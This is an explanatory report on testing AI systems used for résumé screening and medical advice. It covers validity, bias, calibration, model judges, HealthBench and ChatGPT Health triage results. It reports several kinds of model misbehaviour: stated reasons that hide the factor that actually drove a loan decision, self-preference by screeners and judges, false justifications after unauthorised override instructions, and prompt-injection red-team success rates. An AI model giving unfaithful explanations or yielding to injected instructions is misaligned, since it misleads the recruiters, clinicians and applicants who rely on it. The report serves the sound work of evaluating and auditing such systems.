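Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest overall criterion validity, 0.96. Most models did well when candidates differed by three qualifications and much worse when they differed by only one. Many applicants for a competitive job are probably that close. Newer models may do better.

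For most models, more than nine in ten errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. An abstention is much less harmful than choosing the weaker candidate if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but it saves the recruiter no work. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

Abstaining between equal candidates was harder for many models, especially when an award or membership stated the candidate's group. Results also depended on the prompt. After the researchers reworded it by hand, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineering fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89. The new wording apparently made the model more willing to abstain in general, which helped on equal pairs and hurt on unequal ones, so testing only one kind of pair would have given a misleading picture of the change.

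The method covers only candidates who can be ranked without weighing one qualification against another. Real recruiters mostly face harder choices, such as between an applicant who knows databases and one who has managed a team. The method also assumes that the job description correctly states what the job needs, so a screener could score perfectly and still choose poor engineers if the listed qualifications don't predict performance. Most of the résumés were also artificial, and criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average when the researchers adapted real résumés from Reddit. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient.

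### Why a fair screener can be no better than a lottery

Suppose 60 of 300 applicants are qualified and the employer has 30 interview places. If the employer chooses interviewees at random, about six of them will be qualified, because a fifth of the applicants are. Any other method unrelated to qualifications will also yield about six on average.

The lottery would still do very well on fairness tests. Apart from chance, it would select every group at the same rate, and the discordant pairs in a paired-profile test would split evenly. These results would be accurate, since a lottery does treat groups equally. But an employer that paid for a screener that chose no better than a lottery would have wasted its money, and rejected applicants might wrongly believe that someone had assessed their merits. A fixed but arbitrary screener is worse than a lottery in one respect, because it may reject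 the same person every time instead of giving them a new chance with each application.

A weak screener can score well on a fairness test, as Llama 3.3 70B did. It abstained in 96% of equal pairs for software engineering, the third-best result of the nine models. On the adapted real résumés for the same kind of job, it picked the better candidate in only 43% of unequal pairs. Nearly all its failures were abstentions, so an employer who chose at random whenever it abstained would choose correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing at random in every pair.

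A model can also be valid but unfair. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at identifying the stronger candidate, but when it had to choose between equally strong candidates, it selected some groups more often than others.

### Six ways of asking for a judgement

Roy and colleagues had four models evaluate résumés and varied the form of the answer. The models judged single résumés with a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, or a checklist of qualifications, and they also compared résumés in pairs and ranked them in sets of four.

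The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which a model's average judgement fell after the researchers removed required qualifications. The first number in each cell is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1, then 5 | 9, then 10 | 12, then 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7, then 12 | 13, then 14 | 11, then 14 |
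| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0, then 2 | 6, then 10 | 11, then 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, then 11 | 11, then 13 | 14, then 14 |

Scores were clearly more sensitive than yes-or-no decisions, though this way of counting exaggerates the difference because it includes any fall in the average, however small. Scores that varied at random would show a fall in about seven of the 14 jobs, while yes-or-no answers that never changed would show none.

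The checklist was an unreliable way to show recruiters which qualifications were missing. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The scores also depended on how much weight each model gave each requirement, which the employer had not decided. For a backend engineering job, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points for missing database experience but 4 for missing experience with automated testing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose by about 2 points when the testing experience was missing. An employer that regards both kinds of experience as essential would have to check for them separately.

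Comparing candidates side by side avoids the need for a cut-off, but the order of the résumés then affects the model's choice. A tester can guard against this by showing the model each pair in both orders and accepting a choice only if the same candidate wins both times.

### The same qualifications in different words

A valid screener should also ignore differences in presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five forms: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with text jumbled as if by a bad file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications.

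Six small open models scored the résumés one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores. In pairs where one candidate was known to be stronger, the best model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored that candidate higher 78.1% of the time. But when the form of both résumés changed, the result of its comparison changed in 29.6% of cases. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%.

These changes included moves from a tie to a one-point lead as well as reversals, and a fifth of the pairs were candidates at the same level, where a small change in score can alter the result. The models are also much weaker than those most employers would use today. Still, the study shows that stability and validity need separate tests. A simple keyword-matching program changed its result in only 4% of comparisons, but it put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

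### Preference for model-written text

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, so it is especially important to test how models judge AI-polished prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human-written one for the same person.

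The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries. After adjusting for writing features such as length and tone, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the main models. This figure is the share of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one, so 82% means that the model chose its own in about 91% of pairs and the human one in 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written summaries.

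The effect could be smaller in real hiring, because the models were given only the two summaries, without the work history or a job description, and had little except style to compare. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text, or taking a vote that included smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%.

There is only weak evidence that applicants should find out which model an employer uses. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, then chose between these and human-written ones. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The human figure came from only 13 research assistants.

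*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed these data to see whether models favoured their own writing beyond their general preference for AI text. After adjusting for how appealing each model's text was and how much each judge liked AI text, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). Any such advantage was therefore far smaller than the general preference. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) likewise found that models preferred AI-written summaries, even those written by a different, smaller model, to human ones.

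Xu and colleagues' results are more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumé summaries to a Llama model's, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own over other models'. Overall, using any capable model seems to matter more for applicants than using the same one as the employer.

This preference can also distort a test of validity. If a tester wrote the strong résumés with a model and took the weak ones from real people, a screener could choose the stronger résumé in every pair by recognising the model's style. Castleman and colleagues used models to write both résumés in their main pairs.

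### When the stated reasons don't explain the decision

A recruiter who reads the model's explanation may still miss errors. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes justified a choice between equal candidates with false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such hidden factors automatically. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested details that might affect a decision. For each detail, the system then made two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without, and used McNemar's test to see whether the detail changed the decisions. If it did, another model checked whether the written reasoning cited it.

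Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version of a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debt was too high relative to income. Its stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, mentioning a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but religion appeared in the reasoning for only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. The search for such factors also found some that testers might not have thought to check, including Spanish fluency in hiring.

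The 12.4% figure probably understates how honest the reasoning was. The model answered each version only once, so some decisions would have changed by chance, and in those cases there was no influence of religion to report. But chance does not explain the overall difference in approval rates, and someone reading a single explanation would have been unlikely to notice that difference.

Asking a model about its principles is not a reliable way to check its decisions. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), older models said that gender should not influence immigration decisions, but their choices slightly favoured women.

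Roy and colleagues tried to override the models' decisions with unauthorised instructions. In all 93 cases where the decision reversed, the justification had a new problem, such as marking a missing qualification as present. This happened in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision did not change. Because the 93 reversals came from manipulation, they don't show how often explanations are wrong in ordinary screening.

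### Can a model say how sure it is?

A model can pass doubtful cases to a person if it can estimate how likely its answers are to be wrong. Testers can have the model state a probability that each answer is correct, then check whether those probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 200 judgements and gets 150 right, then states 60% in another 100 and gets 60 right. At the higher level, it was right only 75% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points. At the lower level there is no gap. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements:

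(200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10

If an employer accepted the model's decisions without human review whenever the model's confidence was at least 90%, it would expect 20 errors in those 200 cases but get 50.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 20% of applicants are qualified, a model that gives every applicant a 20% chance of being qualified is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish the qualified from the unqualified. Suitability scores, such as MiniMax-M3's 72 for a software engineer, cannot be read as probabilities unless someone has compared such scores with outcomes.

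### Predicting the wrong outcome

A model can be accurate and well calibrated in predicting something other than what its deployer wants to know. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a widely used health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because costs did not reflect needs equally in the two groups.

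Even the right outcome can mislead if past decisions changed it. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to patients with at least a 30% risk of readmission. In a group of 100 similar patients, the risk is 40% without extra care and 20% with it. If 80 of them received it, about 16 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20 would be readmitted, for a recorded rate of 24%. A model trained on all 100 records would put such patients below the threshold, and the hospital would withhold the care that had lowered their risk.

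The usual solution is to train the model only on patients who did not receive extra care, which gives the correct figure of 40%. This works only if, among patients with the same recorded details, who received extra care was unrelated to their risk. If doctors chose the sicker patients for reasons missing from the records, the estimate would be too low.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would account for this problem when writing the code for a prediction model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and job training. Without a hint, the six older models never handled it correctly in child welfare or health care. The five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of job-training responses. The job-training data came from a well-known study,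 which may explain the higher figure. When the prompt explained in plain language how past decisions affected outcomes, the newer models did so at least 99% of the time.

This makes the analyst's instructions very important, but analysts may leave the choice to the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

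The newer models often identified the problem without fixing it. In 86 of 150 child-welfare responses generated without a hint, the explanation acknowledged that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Of those 86, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate the risk without intervention, which an analyst who ran the code without reading the text would miss.

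## How is bias measured when the model writes text and a person decides?

Suppose a recruiter reads model-written summaries of 300 résumés and picks 30 people to interview. The recruiter's choices have a selection rate, but the summaries do not, so a tester who has only the summaries cannot calculate an impact ratio. The same is true of clinical notes and chatbot advice. Differences in wording may still change who gets an interview, for example if the model calls one applicant "compassionate" but leaves the word out for an applicant whose résumé differs only in the name.

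Testers can compare the texts a model writes for different groups. This takes little work, but it doesn't show whether a difference would affect the reader's decision. Testers can also have people, or a second language model in their place, make decisions from the texts, and then compare the groups' selection rates.

### Equal overlap scores, unequal interview rates

Zollo and colleagues measured both the text and the decisions in a résumé-summary experiment. GPT-4o wrote 250 résumés for a social work job in New York, and the researchers made four versions of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Five small models summarised all 1,000 versions in two or three sentences. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries for the ROUGE overlap score. The researchers also used it to simulate the hiring manager, who rated each summary from 1 to 10 and offered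 an interview for a 9 or 10.

The researchers used a version of ROUGE that finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "Maria is a compassionate social worker with ten years of experience", which has 11 words. A summary that leaves out only "compassionate" and one that leaves out only "a" would each match 10 of the 11 words, or 0.91, although a hiring manager would care only about the loss of "compassionate".

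This explains how interview rates could differ more between groups than each model's average score, which differed by at most 0.02. The table compares two summaries of the same résumé by Qwen-2, one of the models.

| | "John Harris" | "Diego Hernandez" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Tone (higher is more positive) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Words suggesting emotional intelligence | 1 | 0 |
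| Simulated decision | Interview | No interview |

Harris got the worse ROUGE score and the interview. His summary called him "dedicated and compassionate", while Hernandez was only "dedicated".

Zollo and colleagues compared the summaries of all the résumés on tone, length, and words that suggest emotional intelligence or reliability, two traits they considered important for social workers. The summaries by Llama-2 and Qwen-2, which produced the larger gaps in interview rates, also differed more between groups on these measures. Gemma-2 had an interview-rate gap of less than two percentage points and did better than Llama-2 on every measure. Five models are too few to show that these measures generally predict interview gaps, but the measures are a better starting point than ROUGE because they relate to what the employer wants.

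The interview gap is uncertain. For Llama-2 it was 5.2 percentage points, or 13 of 250 résumés. If about 37% of applicants got interviews, a two-proportion z-test would give a z of only about 1.2, although a paired test might be more sensitive. To check whether the simulated manager was reacting to the names instead of the summaries, Zollo and colleagues also had Llama-2 summarise the résumés without names, then added the names before the manager saw the summaries. Interview rates then ranged from 36.4% to 38.4%, a gap of five résumés. The researchers conclude that the summaries caused most of the original gap. That is plausible, but the difference between 13 résumés and 5 is weak evidence, particularly as the settings let both models' answers vary at random.

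### Gender in summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used real descriptions of older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London local authority. Rickman selected 617 descriptions of 200 to 500 words and had Llama 3 make a second version of each with the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions of each description under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

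Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes or in the use of any word, while Gemma showed many. The table gives counts for some of the words Gemma used.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

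The last row reflects a difference in style. Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while the man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". Other differences could affect care. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that were missing from the original records and found 18 in about 1.6 million checks, so the differences came mainly from omitting women's conditions rather than inventing men's.

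Tone was harder to measure. Rickman tried three automatic sentiment tools and dropped one because it scored the original records differently when only the gender was changed. The other two both scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but their scores were almost uncorrelated (0.09), and they gave conflicting results on whether longer summaries were more positive. Even a reliable tone score would need interpreting. A positive summary probably helps a job applicant, but it may hurt someone applying for care, because councils allocate care by need.

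No care worker made decisions from these summaries, so the study doesn't show that women would have received less care. The overall gaps in the use of health terms were modest, at 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. Llama 3 may have had an advantage, since it had corrected and rewritten the records that all four models summarised. Still, the two newer models differed enough that a council choosing between them would have had good reason to run this test first.

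Statistical tests can also miss a rare phrase that matters. BART used the word "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. But in one pair of summaries, only the woman's version contained the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and a social worker might well act on that.

### How a name changes the wording

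*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that separated the facts in a summary from the opinion. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from official US job descriptions and made eight versions of each, with names representing men and women from four racial groups. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote nearly a million four-sentence summaries. The first three sentences had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited a particular job. The prompts required gender-neutral pronouns, and almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name.

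On average, the applicant's name made little difference to the text. Length differed by less than one word between groups, tone scores were nearly identical, and the factual sentences were largely accurate. Differences appeared in the fourth sentence, and only in a minority of cases. For one chief executive job, Llama's text described an applicant as having "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but "staff management" under a Black man's name. The second phrase suggests more strongly that the applicant has already managed staff.

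To separate the effect of a name from chance, Nghiem and colleagues also ran every prompt twice with the same name. They counted a change in wording as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between these repeated runs. In the three open-weight models, swapping the name produced large changes more often than repeating the prompt did. In GPT-4o-mini, the rate of large changes was close to that expected from chance.

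The researchers then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. They calculated how often two versions of the same applicant would get different decisions with a cut-off of 6. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if k versions pass, the share of pairs with different decisions is k × (8 − k) / 28. If six pass, for example, the share is 12/28, or 43%. The table gives the averages for summaries written by Gemma.

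| What the rating model read | Pairs with different decisions, GPT-4o-mini rating | Pairs with different decisions, Gemma rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the models read the original résumés. That pattern almost disappeared when the models read only the fourth sentence, probably because the names were gone, but individual decisions became less stable. Nghiem and colleagues call this *symmetric instability*. An applicant's result depends on the name, but no group gains or loses overall, so an impact ratio would not detect it.

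The full summaries were about as stable as the résumés, so the risk is greatest when a recruiter reads only the final assessment. Even with full summaries, ratings varied more for the applicants whose fourth sentence had changed most. Much of the instability was not specific to names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name caused a large change in wording, repeating the prompt with the same name also caused one. A deployer could find many of the unstable cases without knowing anyone's race or gender, by running each résumé twice and sending those with large differences to a person.

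A difference in wording may also come from the text the model is given. According to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Kaplan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and independence in recommendation letters for men than in those for women. Keita and colleagues found a similar pattern when five models wrote short hiring recommendations. Words associated with warmth made up a larger share of the adjectives for women, by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. But the models were working from the résumés with gendered wording described earlier, and they had mostly repeated that wording. When the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from it, only one of 16 comparisons was significant, and it ran against the stereotype.

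### Advice given in a conversation

People who ask a chatbot for medical or financial advice usually ask follow-up questions, but many bias tests send a single prompt. Zollo and colleagues tried to measure the difference in their multi-turn experiment, in which the fairness ranking of two chatbots reversed. Two models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, which the researchers used to ask about gay people. They placed each question after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges, then counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated as toxic. The effect of the earlier exchanges varied with the chatbot, the subject and the model that wrote the questions.

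Gemma-2-9B, one of the two chatbots tested, had written all the earlier replies in these scripted conversations, so it was continuing its own conversation while the other chatbot was continuing one Gemma had written. Each prompt also told the chatbot that it could be negative. The experiment therefore suggests that a single-question result may not carry over to a conversation, but it can't show how often real users would get biased advice. A more realistic test would describe the same medical problem under different identities, let each conversation develop, and compare the advice at the end.

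### Expert graders

Word counts can show that two texts differ, but it takes judgement to decide whether an omission is dangerous or a recommendation is sound. The usual standard is a panel of experts who grade each text, often on a five-point scale.

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies, published up to July 2025, in which people graded models' answers. In 22 of them, only one or two people did the grading, so one person's habits could strongly affect the result. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Some of these clinicians graded how easily patients would understand an answer, which patients could judge better.

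The criteria also varied. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies did not define their criteria at all. In 23 studies, the researchers wrote their own scoring guide. Only 12 of the 71 studies assessed whether an answer could cause harm, and 8 checked whether the model answered a repeated question consistently. The limitation the studies reported most often was the graders' subjectivity. Two studies that report an average of 4.2 out of 5 may therefore have measured different things.

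### Model judges

Experts are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of summaries, so many researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the output of another model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 health care studies that used model judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. In 36 of the 49 studies, the researchers did not test the judge for any bias, and only one study checked for demographic bias. A judge that gives higher scores to answers about one group could create a false gap in a bias test or hide a real one.

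Agreement between judges and people was higher for structured documents (0.82 to 0.93) than for complex reasoning (0.47 to 0.71), though the studies used different statistics, so the ranges are only roughly comparable. The low figures partly reflect disagreement among the experts. On MedHELM, a set of medical tests, agreement was 0.47 between the judges and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

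A judge model can agree with experts on most answers and still miss serious faults. Suppose experts find that 5 of 100 chatbot answers are dangerous. A judge that passes every answer would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every dangerous one. Li and colleagues add that a judge from the same family as the model under test may have learned the same medical errors and so mark wrong answers as correct. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family.

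Model judges also tend to favour their own answers, much as the screeners in the previous section favoured their own résumé summaries. A simple comparison of scores can't prove this, because a judge's own answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), on panels of model judges, discusses several ways of adjusting for quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the ranks outside judges give the same answer. In a test on medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges probably preferred a familiar style or content.

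The preference may extend to models from the same developer. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed, it found that judges were modestly less likely to rate an answer as unacceptable if it came from a model by their own developer. An employer or hospital that uses a single judge to compare suppliers' models could therefore give one supplier a small, undeserved advantage.

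Judges can also grade severity unreliably, and none of the 49 studies in the health care review tested for this. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had judges of several sizes grade conversations from a Norwegian safety test on a five-level scale. The smallest judge, a version of Qwen3.5, gave a passing or low-severity grade to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated high or critical. Two larger versions did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the conversations again. GPT-5's original grades were the standard, so any mistakes it shared with the other judges would not appear in these figures.

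The larger judges often disagreed about the exact grade, but usually by one level, so their scores are more useful for comparing two systems than for deciding whether one is safe enough. Average scores can also hide severe failures. On a scale from 0 (most severe failure) to 4 (no problem), nine answers graded 4 and one graded 0 have the same average as six graded 4 and four graded 3. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the share of critical failures separately from the average score.

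## How is the safety of a model's advice tested?

Safety depends on how badly errors hurt people as well as how often, so the more accurate of two models can be the less safe one. Suppose two medical chatbots answer the same 100 questions. Chatbot A makes eight minor mistakes, such as advising a doctor's visit for a cold. Chatbot B makes one minor mistake and three severe ones, such as telling someone with a stroke to rest at home. B is more accurate, at 96% compared with 92%. But if a severe mistake counts as much as ten minor ones, B does much worse:

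A: 8 × 1 = 8

B: 1 × 1 + 3 × 10 = 31

The weight of ten is a value judgement. A tester can check how much it matters by finding the weight at which the ranking changes. With a weight of w, B's total is 1 + 3w. This equals A's total of 8 when w is about 2.3, so anyone who thinks a missed stroke is more than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment should prefer A.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) used severity weights to compare models' advice on cases that primary-care doctors take to specialists. The advice contained an error that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. For comparison, doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, according to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), so a tester who looked only for false or harmful statements would miss most of them.

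Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of case. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from omissions from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several "Golden Hour" scenarios but 4 in one "Harm Reduction" scenario. Most of these scores are based on one response each, so they are better for finding problems than for estimating how common those problems are.

Severe mistakes are usually rare, which makes them hard to measure. If a model makes none in n independent cases, its true rate of severe mistakes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that is 1%. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If one in 100,000 of them got dangerous advice, that would be about 2,300 people a week. Ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 cases without a severe mistake.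 Testers therefore concentrate on cases where a mistake would be dangerous, but the resulting error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

### Scripted cases and grading rubrics

The simplest safety test is a set of scripted cases, in which clinicians describe invented patients and agree on the right advice for each. When the model answers in free text, testers often grade the answer with a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points.

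HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the criteria for grading the answers. A model judge checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

A less safe answer can get a higher score. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and a total of 12 points for explaining possible causes, asking about medication and using plain language. An answer that earns those 12 points but never mentions an ambulance scores 60%, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 40%.

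The table shows the HealthBench scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected in September. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional is a separate test of how well models help clinicians.

| Test (maximum 100) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
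| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench, it deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The adjustment changes the ranking. Without it, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9. OpenAI believes the best models are approaching HealthBench's "noise ceiling", where random variation makes further progress hard to see. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead.

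*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on the 610 HealthBench conversations related to mental health. The top five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, were statistically tied, with scores from 0.610 to 0.627. Three AI judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, but the most lenient judge gave scores about 0.12 higher than the strictest, so whether a model met a fixed pass mark could depend on the judge.

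Only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm. If a model with an average of 0.62 scored zero on all 19, its average would fall by about 0.02, roughly the gap between first and fifth place. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that a model is safe for mental health support.

HealthBench grades one reply to a fixed conversation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) instead tested ten models in conversations of up to 15 turns, across 1,200 scenarios. A model can then ask for missing information, but mistakes can also build up.

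### Adversarial testing

OpenAI runs adversarial tests, a form of red teaming, in which simulated users adapt to the model's replies in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It checks every reply for safety, because a dangerous answer partway through can do harm even if the last one is fine. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas, but notes that the conversations are deliberately difficult and do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

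The result of an adversarial test also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. One test covered *prompt injection*, in which outside text contains instructions meant to redirect the model. Attackers had 15 attempts per scenario and succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios involved coding and computer use, so the figures don't show how often a job applicant could manipulate an AI screener by hiding instructions in a résumé.

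### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

The most widely discussed safety test of medical advice is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). It tested how urgently ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, told patients to seek care. Testing began two days after OpenAI launched the service on January 7, 2026.

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, and the other gave only symptoms and medical history. They then varied four details of each of the 60 cases: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each detail had two options, which made 16 combinations per case and 960 responses in total.

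Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each case. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half the cases. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case requires, and *over-triage* means advising more.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
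| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The table in the paper's supplement shows that 35% of answers were correct for patients who could stay at home and 48% for emergencies, so the error rates were 65% and 52%. The abstract gives the 35% and 48% figures immediately after mentioning dangerous failures, which makes them easy to misread as error rates.

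The 52% figure comes from 33 errors in 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with measurements. The chatbot's explanations often described the patient's stable readings as reassuring, so the extra information may have made its advice less safe.

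After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added cases of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases, which lowered the overall under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The researchers chose the mix of conditions, so neither rate is an estimate of how often the chatbot fails real patients. In the published peer review, the same reviewer pointed out that changing the patient details rarely changed the advice, so the study was not equivalent to 960 separate tests.

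Race and gender had no significant effect. Among urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are consistent with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage that white patients had. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not demonstrate equal treatment. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the comparison mixes the effect of race with the effect of mentioning it.

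Reassurance from friends or family did affect the advice. In the cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. According to the abstract, most shifts were towards less urgent care. The majority was small, at 21 of 40.

The researchers also tested whether a banner offering crisis support appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses, with no clear pattern. For one patient who had considered a method, it appeared all 16 times when the case included no laboratory results and never when it included them. According to the abstract, the banner appeared more often when patients had no specific method, but the rates were close (25 of 128 responses, or 20%, compared with 16 of 96, or 17%). The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the banner was unreliable than that it appeared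 more often for lower-risk patients.

### The same cases in different formats

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with instructions that patients rarely give a chatbot. They told it to choose one of four letters, explain its choice and state its confidence. It had to use only the information provided and answer even if it would normally ask questions.

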